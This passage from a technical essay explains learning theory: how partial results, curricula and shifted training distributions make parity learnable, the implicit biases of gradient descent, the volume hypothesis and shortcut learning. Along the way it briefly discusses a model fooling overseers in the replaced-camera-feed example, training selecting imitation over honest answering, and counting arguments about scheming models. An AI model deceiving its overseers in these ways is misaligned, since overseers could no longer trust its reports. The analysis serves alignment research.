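When the training data also include partial results, gradient descent may easily learn a function it could not otherwise learn. The same can happen if the training inputs have a different distribution, or if training starts from a model that has already learned something relevant.

### An eight-bit parity in seven steps

Suppose the label y is the parity of eight secret bits among 50. Call the secret bits x₁ to x₈. Multiplying two numbers at a time gives the label in seven steps:

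a₁ = x₁x₂, a₂ = x₃x₄, a₃ = x₅x₆, a₄ = x₇x₈
b₁ = a₁a₂, b₂ = a₃a₄
y = b₁b₂

A learner that sees only y has to find one set among about 537 million. If each training example also lists the partial results, learning a₁ means finding one pair among 1,225. Later steps can also use earlier partial results as inputs, which raises the number of possible pairs to at most 1,540.

The gradient also points to the right pair of inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit that takes a weighted average m of its inputs, then outputs −cos(πm). Training has to find weights of ½ for x₁ and x₂ and zero for all other inputs, so that m is 1, 0 or −1 and the output equals x₁x₂.

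Start with a weight of 1/50 on every bit and use half the squared error as the loss. Apart from its sign, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is, for the weight on bit j, the average over inputs of

target × xⱼ × π·sin(πm).

When the target is a₁, this average is about 0.18 for x₁ and x₂ and about −0.0007 for every other bit. About a thousand examples are enough to tell x₁ and x₂ from the other bits. When the target is y, the average is only about 0.00000001 in size even for the eight secret bits, and it would take about 10¹⁶ examples to bring the sampling error down to that size. The later steps work much like the first, with partial results in place of bits.

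This is consistent with Kearns's theorem, which limits what a learner can find out from queries about the input and the final label. Here the learner can also make queries about a₁.

### Building long chains from short ones

Partial results can also come from easier versions of the same task. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that requires looking things up in a chain of tables. Half of the tables are in the input, and the model has to learn the others in training. In the paper's illustration, someone reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and has to work out what day John plays. To answer, the reader has to know that a quarterback plays football, which isn't in the text.

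In the formal version, each table rearranges N items, and the chain alternates between k hidden tables and k given ones. About kN·log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables. But if an SQ learner sees only k-step chains, either the number of queries or the precision it needs must grow like N raised to a power proportional to k. In practice, the running time or the number of examples grows exponentially with k.

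Wang and colleagues proved that a curriculum removes this exponential barrier. Training starts with one-step chains, then moves to chains of two steps, four, and so on up to k. At each stage, one more layer of the transformer learns to join two chains of the length the layer below already handles.

Mixing all the lengths together from the start also works. A layer gets almost no gradient until the layer below it has learned its part, so the model learns the short chains first even without a set order. In an experiment, a more standard transformer learned the four-step task from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four steps, while one trained only on four-step examples failed.

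The proof covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, which let each position in a sequence draw on other positions. Wang and colleagues also fixed some of its weights in advance to match the solution they had in mind. Their bound on the number of examples per stage is polynomial but can still be large. It grows like k⁴N⁶, where k is the number of steps and N is the number of items. For 16 steps and five items, that is about a billion, before constants and logarithms.

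### Learning with written steps, then without them

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Two papers from 2026 prove that a transformer can learn parity with such steps and then compute it without them, a change called internalisation.

Huang and colleagues used a tree of pairs like the one above. At first the model sees all the partial results. Each later stage of training blanks out another level of the tree, and another layer learns to compute from the outputs of the layers below. In their experiment, a four-layer model learned the parity of 16 bits out of 30 in 2,000 training steps, though there are 145 million ways to choose those 16 bits. It then answered every validation example correctly without written steps.

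In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) add the secret bits one at a time. Their one-layer model takes a weighted sum of bits, written as 0 or 1, and a fixed function turns even sums into 0 and odd sums into 1. The model therefore only has to find a weight of 1 for each secret bit and 0 for the rest. Once it can compute the parity of the first t secret bits directly, the next phase trains it to compute the parity of the first t + 1.

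At that moment the model does no better than chance on the new target, because its set of bits is missing one. But its weights are close to a solution. Raising the weight on the missing bit moves the output towards the correct label on every input where that bit is 1. Raising the weight on a bit outside the secret set does this on only half of the inputs where that bit is 1.

| Theorem | Stages | Gradient steps per stage | Examples per stage |
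|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chains of k steps over N items | log₂ k + 1 | 2 | about k⁴N⁶, times logarithms |
| Huang and colleagues, parity of k bits out of n | log₂ k | 1 | slightly more than n² |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, parity of k bits out of n | k | proportional to n | about n³, times a logarithm |

Both parity proofs cover training that updates only the attention weights and rounds them to whole numbers, after every step in one proof and every phase in the other. Huang and colleagues also build the shape of the tree into the network by specifying which level each layer should compute, so the network has to learn which bits are secret but not how to organise the calculation.

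Written steps may also help a model generalise. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a bound for parity that grows linearly with the input length when the model writes out its steps, and exponentially when it does not. They assume the learner finds solutions with small parameters and a flat loss around them, so their result does not show that gradient descent would find such solutions.

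A model that has internalised the steps may have learned something other than the original procedure. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total modulo a small number over 15 to 25 steps. Models that saw only final answers failed to learn the task, while models trained with written steps learned it and stayed accurate on test sequences drawn from a different distribution. After the written steps were removed, many models still did well on ordinary test sequences, but far fewer did well on those from the different distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that removing the steps can lead a model to a shortcut. This cannot happen in their proof, partly because the function that distinguishes odd from even is fixed.

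### Choosing different training inputs

Sometimes changing the training inputs is enough, without providing partial results. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) study cases in which training on one distribution of inputs makes it feasible to learn a function that the developers want to use on another. The labels come from the same target function for both distributions.

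If each training bit in the eight-bit parity example is instead +1 with probability 15/16, its average is 7/8. The correlation between a secret bit and the label is then (7/8)⁷, or 0.39, because multiplying the two cancels that bit and leaves the seven others. For any other bit, the correlation is (7/8)⁹, or 0.30. A learner can measure all 50 correlations, pick the eight largest and compute the parity of those bits. Because these are the secret bits, its answers are also correct on uniformly random inputs.

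Medvedev and colleagues proved that gradient descent can use this difference when it trains a network one layer at a time. In experiments, a network with one hidden layer also learned parities of many bits when trained with standard gradient descent.

The order and distribution of the training data can help too. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) shows that SGD can efficiently learn functions that depend on only a few input bits when the inputs form a random walk, in which each input is a small change from the last. With parity, flipping a bit changes the label only if it is one of the secret bits, so consecutive inputs can reveal which bits matter. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of functions are learnable from a suitable training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

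These results would mean little if the training distribution could depend on the target in any way, because someone who already knew the function could encode a description of it in the choice of inputs. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a specially built network could decode such a description and so learn any function that a reasonably small circuit computes, but they call this a form of "cheating". It is not yet known whether a suitable distribution exists for every such function when the network is a standard one.

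### Starting from a trained model

The inequality that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for gradients helps explain why earlier training matters. At any one setting of the parameters, the squared lengths of the target-dependent part of the gradient, summed over all parities, total at most G². So at most G²/s² parities can produce a signal of length s or more. With G = 10 and s = 0.1, that is at most 10,000 of the roughly one billion parities of 30 bits.

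This limits how many parities gradient descent can detect from one starting point, but not which ones. If the starting weights are random, the secret parity is very unlikely to be among the ones it can detect. In the proof by Tsilivis and colleagues, each training phase ends with weights from which gradient descent can detect the next target. A lower bound for random starting weights therefore doesn't apply to a model whose earlier training taught it parts of the answer.

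Earlier training can remove the barrier only if it is relevant to the task. If someone chose a parity at random after a language model had finished its first round of training, the inequality would apply to that model just as it does to an untrained network, because the model's weights could not contain information about the choice.

Many of the facts a language model would have to report to answer questions honestly also helped it predict text in earlier training, so honest question answering is unlike a freshly chosen parity. This removes one argument that honesty is unreachable, but it does not show how much further training honesty would need. Earlier training could also make imitation easier, because it teaches a model to predict what people write.

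### Who supplies the steps

To write a₁ next to an example, someone has to know that x₁ and x₂ are in the secret set. Whoever prepares the full list of partial results already knows the function the model is supposed to learn. Most tasks also lack parity's obvious decomposition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using their curriculum in a large language model would require some rule for dividing the reasoning into stages.

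In the diamond example, a useful intermediate step might be "the camera feed has been replaced". An overseer who could check that statement would not be fooled by the picture. If overseers instead write steps that seem right to them but are wrong, the model will learn to reproduce their faulty reasoning.

Starting with easy questions avoids part of this problem, because people can answer those correctly. But the curriculum of Wang and colleagues includes correct labels for chains of every length, so their theorem does not show that a model trained on chains of up to eight steps would handle 16 without further labels. Overseers who want honest answers to questions beyond their own ability are in a similar position to someone with labels only for the shorter chains.

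Even correct steps can be hard to learn from if they come from several people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers sources that always reach the same correct answer by different valid routes. Each source would be easy to learn from on its own. The difficulty can arise when two sources cover different kinds of questions and the learner can't work out which source would handle a new one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can then do noticeably better than guessing in some cases, even though every training example names its source.

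Learning is similarly hard when a growing number of sources are mixed at random and the examples don't name their source. In that setting, a modest set of examples from a single source would be enough. Learning can also be efficient if the learner chooses which examples to have explained over several rounds, with a single source giving the explanations in each round. These hardness results concern the worst case, so they do not show that ordinary collections of human reasoning are this hard to learn from. How much a learner can do when some steps are missing remains open.

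Training on correct steps can also leave two ways of producing the final answer tied on loss. If the eight-bit problem includes the bit z from the earlier variant, which matches the label throughout training, and the model must also produce the partial results, it can't reach a low loss just by copying z. It can learn the products that lead to b₁ and b₂. For the final label, however, it can either multiply b₁ by b₂ or copy z, and both are correct on every training example. The steps therefore make the parity learnable but don't give it a lower loss on the final answer than copying z.

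## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that all fit the data

The training loss is the same whether the model multiplies b₁ by b₂ or copies z, so which function it learns depends on the implicit bias of the training procedure. Mathematicians have worked out exactly what that bias is for a few simple models, and it does not always favour the function the developers intended.

### The nearest solution that fits

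Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). Starting with both weights at zero, gradient descent ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the pairs that fit.

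The same is true of any linear model that has more weights than training examples and can fit every example. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, y the list of labels, w the list of weights, and ½‖Xw − y‖² the loss.

1. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the training inputs at every step.
2. With small enough steps, the loss falls to zero, so training ends at some w* with Xw* = y.
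3. Let v be any other solution that fits. Then X(v − w*) = 0, so v − w* is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w*.
4. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v − w*‖², so v has a larger norm than w*.

Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that training from any other starting point ends at the fitting solution closest to that point. The proof does not involve learning time. With several examples, gradient descent fits some combinations of them sooner than others, but this does not affect where it ends.

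If the starting weights are random, so is the solution that training reaches. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then ends at the smallest-norm solution, (1, 2), plus a random multiple of (2, −1), the direction in which changing the weights doesn't affect the output on the training example. On a new input, (3, −1), the smallest-norm solution gives +1. About 63 per cent of random starts also give a positive output, and the rest give a negative one. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, more than 99.9 per cent give a positive output.

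The proof works only if the output is linear in the parameters. The earlier three-parameter model multiplied u by v, and training it with c = 0.5 and no weight decay did not end at the smallest-norm solution.

### The widest margin

In classification, the labels are +1 and −1, and the usual loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−label × output)). This loss never reaches zero, but it keeps shrinking as the outputs grow with the correct sign. The weights therefore grow without limit, and their direction matters rather than their size.

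Vardi explains a theorem by Soudry and colleagues for linear models. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent with small steps approaches the direction of the w that solves

minimise ‖w‖, subject to (label × w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary between the two classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent converges to it whatever the starting weights.

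Training can take extremely long to approach this limit. The remaining distance after T steps is generally proportional to 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A run at 1,000 steps would have to continue to about a million steps to halve the distance, and to about a trillion to halve it again.

The preference also depends on how the model is built. Suppose each weight is the product of two parameters, so that w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. This model can compute the same functions as before, but gradient descent now favours solutions whose weights have the smallest total absolute value for a given margin. In the earlier example, where the input (1, 2) has the label +1, the original model's weights approach the direction (1, 2). The product model's weights approach the direction (0, 1), which gives the first number no influence. The original model therefore classifies the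 input (3, −1) as +1, while the product model classifies it as −1.

Here a difference in growth rates does determine the outcome. In the original model, the two weights grow in the ratio 1 to 2 throughout. In the product version, each weight grows in proportion to its own size, as u·v did, so the ratio keeps shifting towards the second weight. But if the parameters start large and training stops at a fixed loss, the product version behaves much like the original.

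For networks with nonlinear units, the known results are weaker. They cover networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For these networks, they guarantee only that training approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and such a point may not even be a local optimum. The results don't cover networks that add a layer's input to its output, as transformers do.

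### A vote that training never shows

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the intended function is easy to learn. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and the label is the majority vote. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1, so two of the eight possible inputs are missing.

We can write any function of such inputs as a sum of products of them, each with a coefficient. The function's degree is the largest number of inputs that any term multiplies together. Majority has degree 3:

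½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

In training, at least one of the first two voters always votes +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. We can use that to replace x₁x₂ in the last term of majority, which leaves a function of degree 2:

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | Degree-2 function |
|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | either | +1 | +1 |
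| one of each | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| one of each | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| both −1 (never in training) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| both −1 (never in training) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If we take the sign of the output as the answer, the degree-2 function copies voter 3 unless the other two both vote +1, so voter 3 can outvote the other two together.

Many other functions also fit, each equal to majority plus (a + b·x₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) for some numbers a and b. Suppose we make the squared coefficients as small as possible at the highest degree, then do the same at the next degree down. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is b − ½, so b must be ½. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is a, so a must be zero. This gives the degree-2 function above, which Abbe and colleagues call the min-degree interpolator.

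A learner with this preference never learns majority from these training data, even though majority on three bits is easy to learn when all eight inputs are present. Both functions have zero training loss, and the result does not rely on any lower bound. The preference also does not depend on which function takes longer to learn.

### From small weights to low degree

In a random features model, this preference follows from the minimum-norm result. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. The model's output is linear in those weights, so gradient descent that starts them at zero finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data.

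High-degree functions need large output weights because random hidden units have only small coefficients on high-degree products of input bits. With d input bits, a random unit's squared coefficient on a product of k bits shrinks on average like 1/dᵏ. Giving that product a coefficient β in the output therefore adds about β²dᵏ to the sum of squared output weights.

Suppose this penalty is exact and the three votes are part of a 15-bit input (d = 15) whose other bits don't matter. Majority then has a penalty of 855, and the degree-2 function has a penalty of 135. The function with the lowest penalty that fits the data still includes the three-way product, but with a coefficient of −1/(d + 1), or about −0.06, compared with −0.5 for majority. This coefficient approaches zero as d grows.

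Abbe and colleagues prove their theorem for the limit in which the number of hidden units tends to infinity and the total number of bits grows while the target depends on a fixed number of them. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover every input outside the missing region and that the hidden units respond to products of every relevant degree. ReLU units don't fully meet this last condition, and a random features model built from them shows no clear bias toward a product of three bits over a product of four.

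The hidden units in this model never learn anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the related point, about the theory of very wide networks, that a theorem about training in which the features barely change may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features.

Abbe and colleagues also prove a version for some linear networks in which every layer is trained. One input bit is always +1 in training, so the network can produce a constant from either that bit or a separate bias term added at the end. If the starting weights are small, the final bias changes much faster than anything else and supplies nearly all of the constant, so the frozen bit contributes almost nothing. Unlike the proof for random features, this one relies on the bias getting ahead early in training.

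### What trained transformers do

Abbe and colleagues also trained transformers on 15-bit inputs, ten times for each task. In one task, the label was the product of two bits, x₀ and x₁, that were never both −1 in training. The transformers learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing inputs, where the correct label is +1.

These transformers let every position draw on every other, whereas language models usually use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. When Abbe and colleagues switched to causal attention and removed the information about each bit's position, the preference for the min-degree interpolator sometimes weakened. They tested products of two bits, one of them fixed at +1 in training. The two-bit term has a coefficient of 1 in the true product and 0 in the min-degree interpolator. The learned coefficient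 averaged 0.55 and 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements they tried, and at most 0.15 in the others. With the position information restored, the largest average was 0.17.

Irrelevant input bits also affected which solution was learned. For a parity of four bits with one bit frozen, a transformer almost recovered the true function when the input contained only those four bits, but it learned the parity of the three unfrozen bits when the input had even a few more. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers also leaned towards the low-degree solution, but they kept part of the high-degree one.

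The preference for low-degree functions is also a problem when training on easy cases. Suppose a network is trained to compute the parity of 15 bits using only inputs with at most six minus ones. A function of degree 6 matches parity on all of these inputs but is badly wrong on many others. In an experiment of this kind, the network learned less of the full parity when the training inputs were limited to fewer minus ones.

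Developers can change which solution gradient descent selects if they know something about the intended function. In one task, the target stayed the same when all the bits were rotated by one place. Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output when the bits were rearranged, and the error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. To use this method for honest answering, developers would need a property that honest answers have and imitated ones lack, and that they could measure without knowing the right answers.

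### Low degree is only one kind of simplicity

The low-degree result does not carry over to inputs with more than two possible values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) consider a target that always equals 1 and training data in which x₁ always equals 1. The constant function 1 has degree zero and fits the data perfectly. But when the other inputs take at least three values each, a random features model with a simple quadratic activation learns the degree-one function ⅖x₁ + ⅗ in the limit.

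They also trained a transformer on inputs that could each be −1, 0 or 1. The label was x₁x₂, and at least one of these two numbers was always 1 in training. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits, but the transformer ended close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs the formula has a much shorter description, since it always equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The transformer's solution looks complicated as a polynomial but simple as a rule. With a learning rate a tenth as large, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps.

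A general claim that training favours simple solutions therefore predicts little unless it specifies the measure of simplicity. It also leaves open whether the simple solution is the right one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that many explanations of deep learning overlook this question. Classical theorems show that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will do about as well on new data as on its training data. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no such theorem links the simplicity of an individual fitting model to good performance on new data. Their argument assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. In the voter example the new data come from a different source, so there is even less reason to expect the simpler function to be the intended one.

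### Gradient descent compared with random guessing

Researchers also study selection by asking how often random parameters that fit the data compute each function. In linear regression, these frequencies exactly match those from gradient descent with random starts. Suppose we repeatedly draw the two weights in the first example from a normal distribution and keep only the draws that fit. The accepted weights have the same distribution as the end points of gradient descent. Both equal (1, 2) plus a random multiple of (2, −1), and 63 per cent give a positive output on (3, −1).

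Mingard and colleagues tested whether something similar is true of neural networks. They compared how often SGD ended at a function f with

P(f) / P(S).

Here P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit the training set S. For each function f that fits S, the formula gives the fraction of random networks fitting S that compute f.

Sampling random parameters until some fit thousands of images would take too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated this share with Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide and approximately when they are merely wide. In one experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and only 100 test images, but there are still about 10³⁰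 ways to label the test images.

The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. For labellings this common, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws.

If this match extended to the policies that interest Christiano, selection would depend mainly on what share of the fitting parameter settings produces each policy. (Arguments that count the scheming models that would fit the training data rely on a link of this kind.)

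But agreement to within a factor of ten is less informative when there are only two candidates. Suppose random sampling would find the intended policy and the imitation policy equally often. If SGD favoured imitation by a factor of ten, p(intended) would fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A correlation that spans many orders of magnitude would not reveal a bias of this size.

The match was also much weaker when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the random draws but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. Average error on new images was 5.8 per cent for random sampling and 13.4 per cent for SGD. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the match depends on a few functions being vastly more probable than the rest, which is less true when the labels contain noise.

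### Estimating volumes

The volume hypothesis applies the same idea to larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose find one version more realistic than the strong one. In that version, the total volume of a low-loss region determines how often training ends there, but the optimiser can affect where in the region it ends.

To measure the volume of the region around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same, researchers move its parameters in random directions until the outputs change by a set small amount. They use the distances to estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in that region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

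They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. One was ordinary, and the other had an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted its ordinary training data but did worse on new images. By the end of training, its volume was smaller than the ordinary network's, as the hypothesis predicts, although it had been larger for much of the first 30,000 steps.

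This is indirect evidence about selection. The two classifiers were trained on different losses, so the experiment does not show that a small volume made SGD less likely to find the poisoned solution. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Each estimate also covers only the region around one trained network, but the same behaviour can occur in many other parts of parameter space, for instance after swapping two hidden units. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring what share of starting points leads to a given behaviour after training, which would be very close to the probability of selection.

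Direct comparisons between SGD and random sampling have disagreed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two of them. In one, researchers guessed parameters until they fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. The other study used more data and estimated that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as networks trained with SGD, or better.

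Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They studied image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, where each parameter could only be +1 or −1. They used a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and is pushed away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to be pushed away from it to visit all combinations equally often.

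For the basic network on handwritten digits, accuracy on new images changed as follows:

| Training images | Typical network that fits | SGD | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Pakman and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, using three networks, two sets of images, and gradient descent with or without small batches. In all 12, the advantage of gradient training was smaller at 600 images than at 30, though in four it grew again between 300 and 600. At 600 images it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 percentage points. Mingard and colleagues had also found that SGD and random sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

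Both trends suggest that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data, but 600 images and binary parameters are far from the conditions in which companies train language models. Pakman and colleagues also measured accuracy on images from the same source as the training set, and two networks can be equally accurate on those images but follow rules that differ on other inputs. In the voter example, majority and the degree-2 function would still fit the data equally well after a million more training votes in which voters 1 and 2 are never both −1.

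## When being learned first decides the outcome

The order in which a network learns solutions can affect the outcome, although the arguments from norm and volume do not involve order. A solution learned early can remove the error that would have trained a competing one, end training, or take up parts of the network that the competing one needs.

### Removing the error

With the usual classification loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the label times the output. This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero and 0.000045 when m = 10, about 11,000 times smaller. The factor depends only on m, not on which part of the network produced the output, so once a shortcut classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example gives every other rule almost no training signal.

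*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some, and the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can reach zero training loss either by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it has no error left to learn chess from. The bit z in the parity problem has the same effect.

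They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

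Their theorem suggests that this effect comes from the features' unequal strength rather than from an early lead that lasts. It treats the output as linear in the parameters and considers two features, where a feature's strength is roughly how much the outputs change when the parameters move in its direction. With weight decay, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The stronger feature is learned faster and also gets a larger final response, but its head start doesn't cause the larger response. A loss of this kind has only one minimum, so training ends there whichever feature the network learns first.

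Changing the penalty can therefore change the result. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, and the network learned the curved boundary. They also tested a version of this penalty on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6 per cent accuracy overall but 40.4 per cent on the worst-classified group. The new penalty lowered overall accuracy to 91.6 per cent but raised accuracy on the worst-classified group to 83.2 per cent.

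### Networks that ignore all but the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In one dataset, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label. For one coordinate, a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so a network needs several thresholds.

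Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the coordinates between examples to find out which ones a trained network used. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. The same happened with 249 complex coordinates and a network with 2,000 hidden units. When they removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

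The same pattern appeared in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. One input coordinate equals the label. A second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1 for positive ones, so at first a weight on it helps about as often as it hurts. After a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the input, the network classifies nearly everything correctly using the first coordinate, and its weights on the second have barely moved. The loss in the proof is zero for examples the network classifies confidently, so almost no error remains.

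These results support the inference from learning speed to selection, but only for training runs of limited length. Training lasted at most 500 epochs and stopped earlier if the loss fell below 0.01. With the default settings for the 50-coordinate data, 500 epochs is about 98,000 steps. Over that many steps, weight decay would shrink a weight by only about 0.5 per cent if nothing else changed it. Shah and colleagues report the same preference under other regularisation settings, but these experiments can't show what would happen in a much longer run.

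### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

In another experiment, the simple coordinate could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each complex coordinate could still predict all of them. The networks nevertheless relied on the simple one and scored about 95 per cent on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

This result only appears to contradict the earlier point that a loss gap favours the better rule. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which is more than the simple coordinate can explain, so the networks must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. They presumably memorised these exceptions, which closes the loss gap without learning the complex rule.

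Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, mainly trained networks on fresh examples throughout, so memorising was useless. The true rule computed the label from one set of bits, for example as their parity, while a shortcut, a simpler function of other bits, gave the same answer on most examples. Networks took longer to learn the true rule when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often, and beyond a certain level of agreement the delay grew sharply. But even when the shortcut was right 99 per cent of the time, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly. With limited data, the delay lowered accuracy.

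So an early lead can be permanent if the network can memorise the exceptions, and temporary if it can't. The theory of early learning does not settle which will happen. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data. They give a general definition of a feature and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a misleading feature is learned faster than the true one early in training. It then infers that the misleading feature's effect will be evident throughout training, although the theorem covers only the early part.

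### Stopping the run

A stopping rule can make the first solution learned the final one. If training ends when the loss or error rate falls below a set level, the first solution to fit the data ends the run. Developers who fix the number of steps in advance avoid this effect, though their runs may still be too short.

The outcome depends on which solution is ahead when both are training together. How long each takes to learn separately is only a rough guide to that, as in the three-parameter model.

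### Occupying the network

Early learning could also block a rival by using up hidden units. Qiu and colleagues found some support for this. In their networks, almost all the units that had learned the shortcut kept computing it, and the network retained the shortcut even after learning the true rule.

But other units learned the true rule, and the two groups of units were largely separate, so a network only 100 units wide had room for both rules. Retraining just the last layer on balanced data then reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut, mainly by shrinking the weights from the shortcut's units. An early solution could block a later one by taking up units only if it left too few usable ones.

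In reinforcement learning, networks can also gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, which Lyle (2022) calls "capacity loss" in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*. In a related test with handwritten digits, capacity loss was greatest in small networks with ReLU units. It could protect an early solution from being replaced, but it concerns targets that change during training. When the intended and imitation policies tie, both already fit the same unchanging targets.

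### Copying by position or by content

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that when two solutions both fit the training data, a property of that data determines which one a small transformer learns. The model reads a sequence of tokens (units of text such as words) in which a special trigger token appears twice. After the second trigger, the model has to produce the token that followed the first.

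During training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If this number is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the token to copy is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. A model can find the answer by content, using a mechanism called an induction head to look for the token that followed the earlier trigger. It can also use position, since the token to copy is always halfway to the second trigger. If a test sequence has gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the right answer is at position 3, while the positional shortcut still leads to position 5.

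If the gap ℓ has probability q(ℓ) in the training data, the max-sum ratio is

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps).

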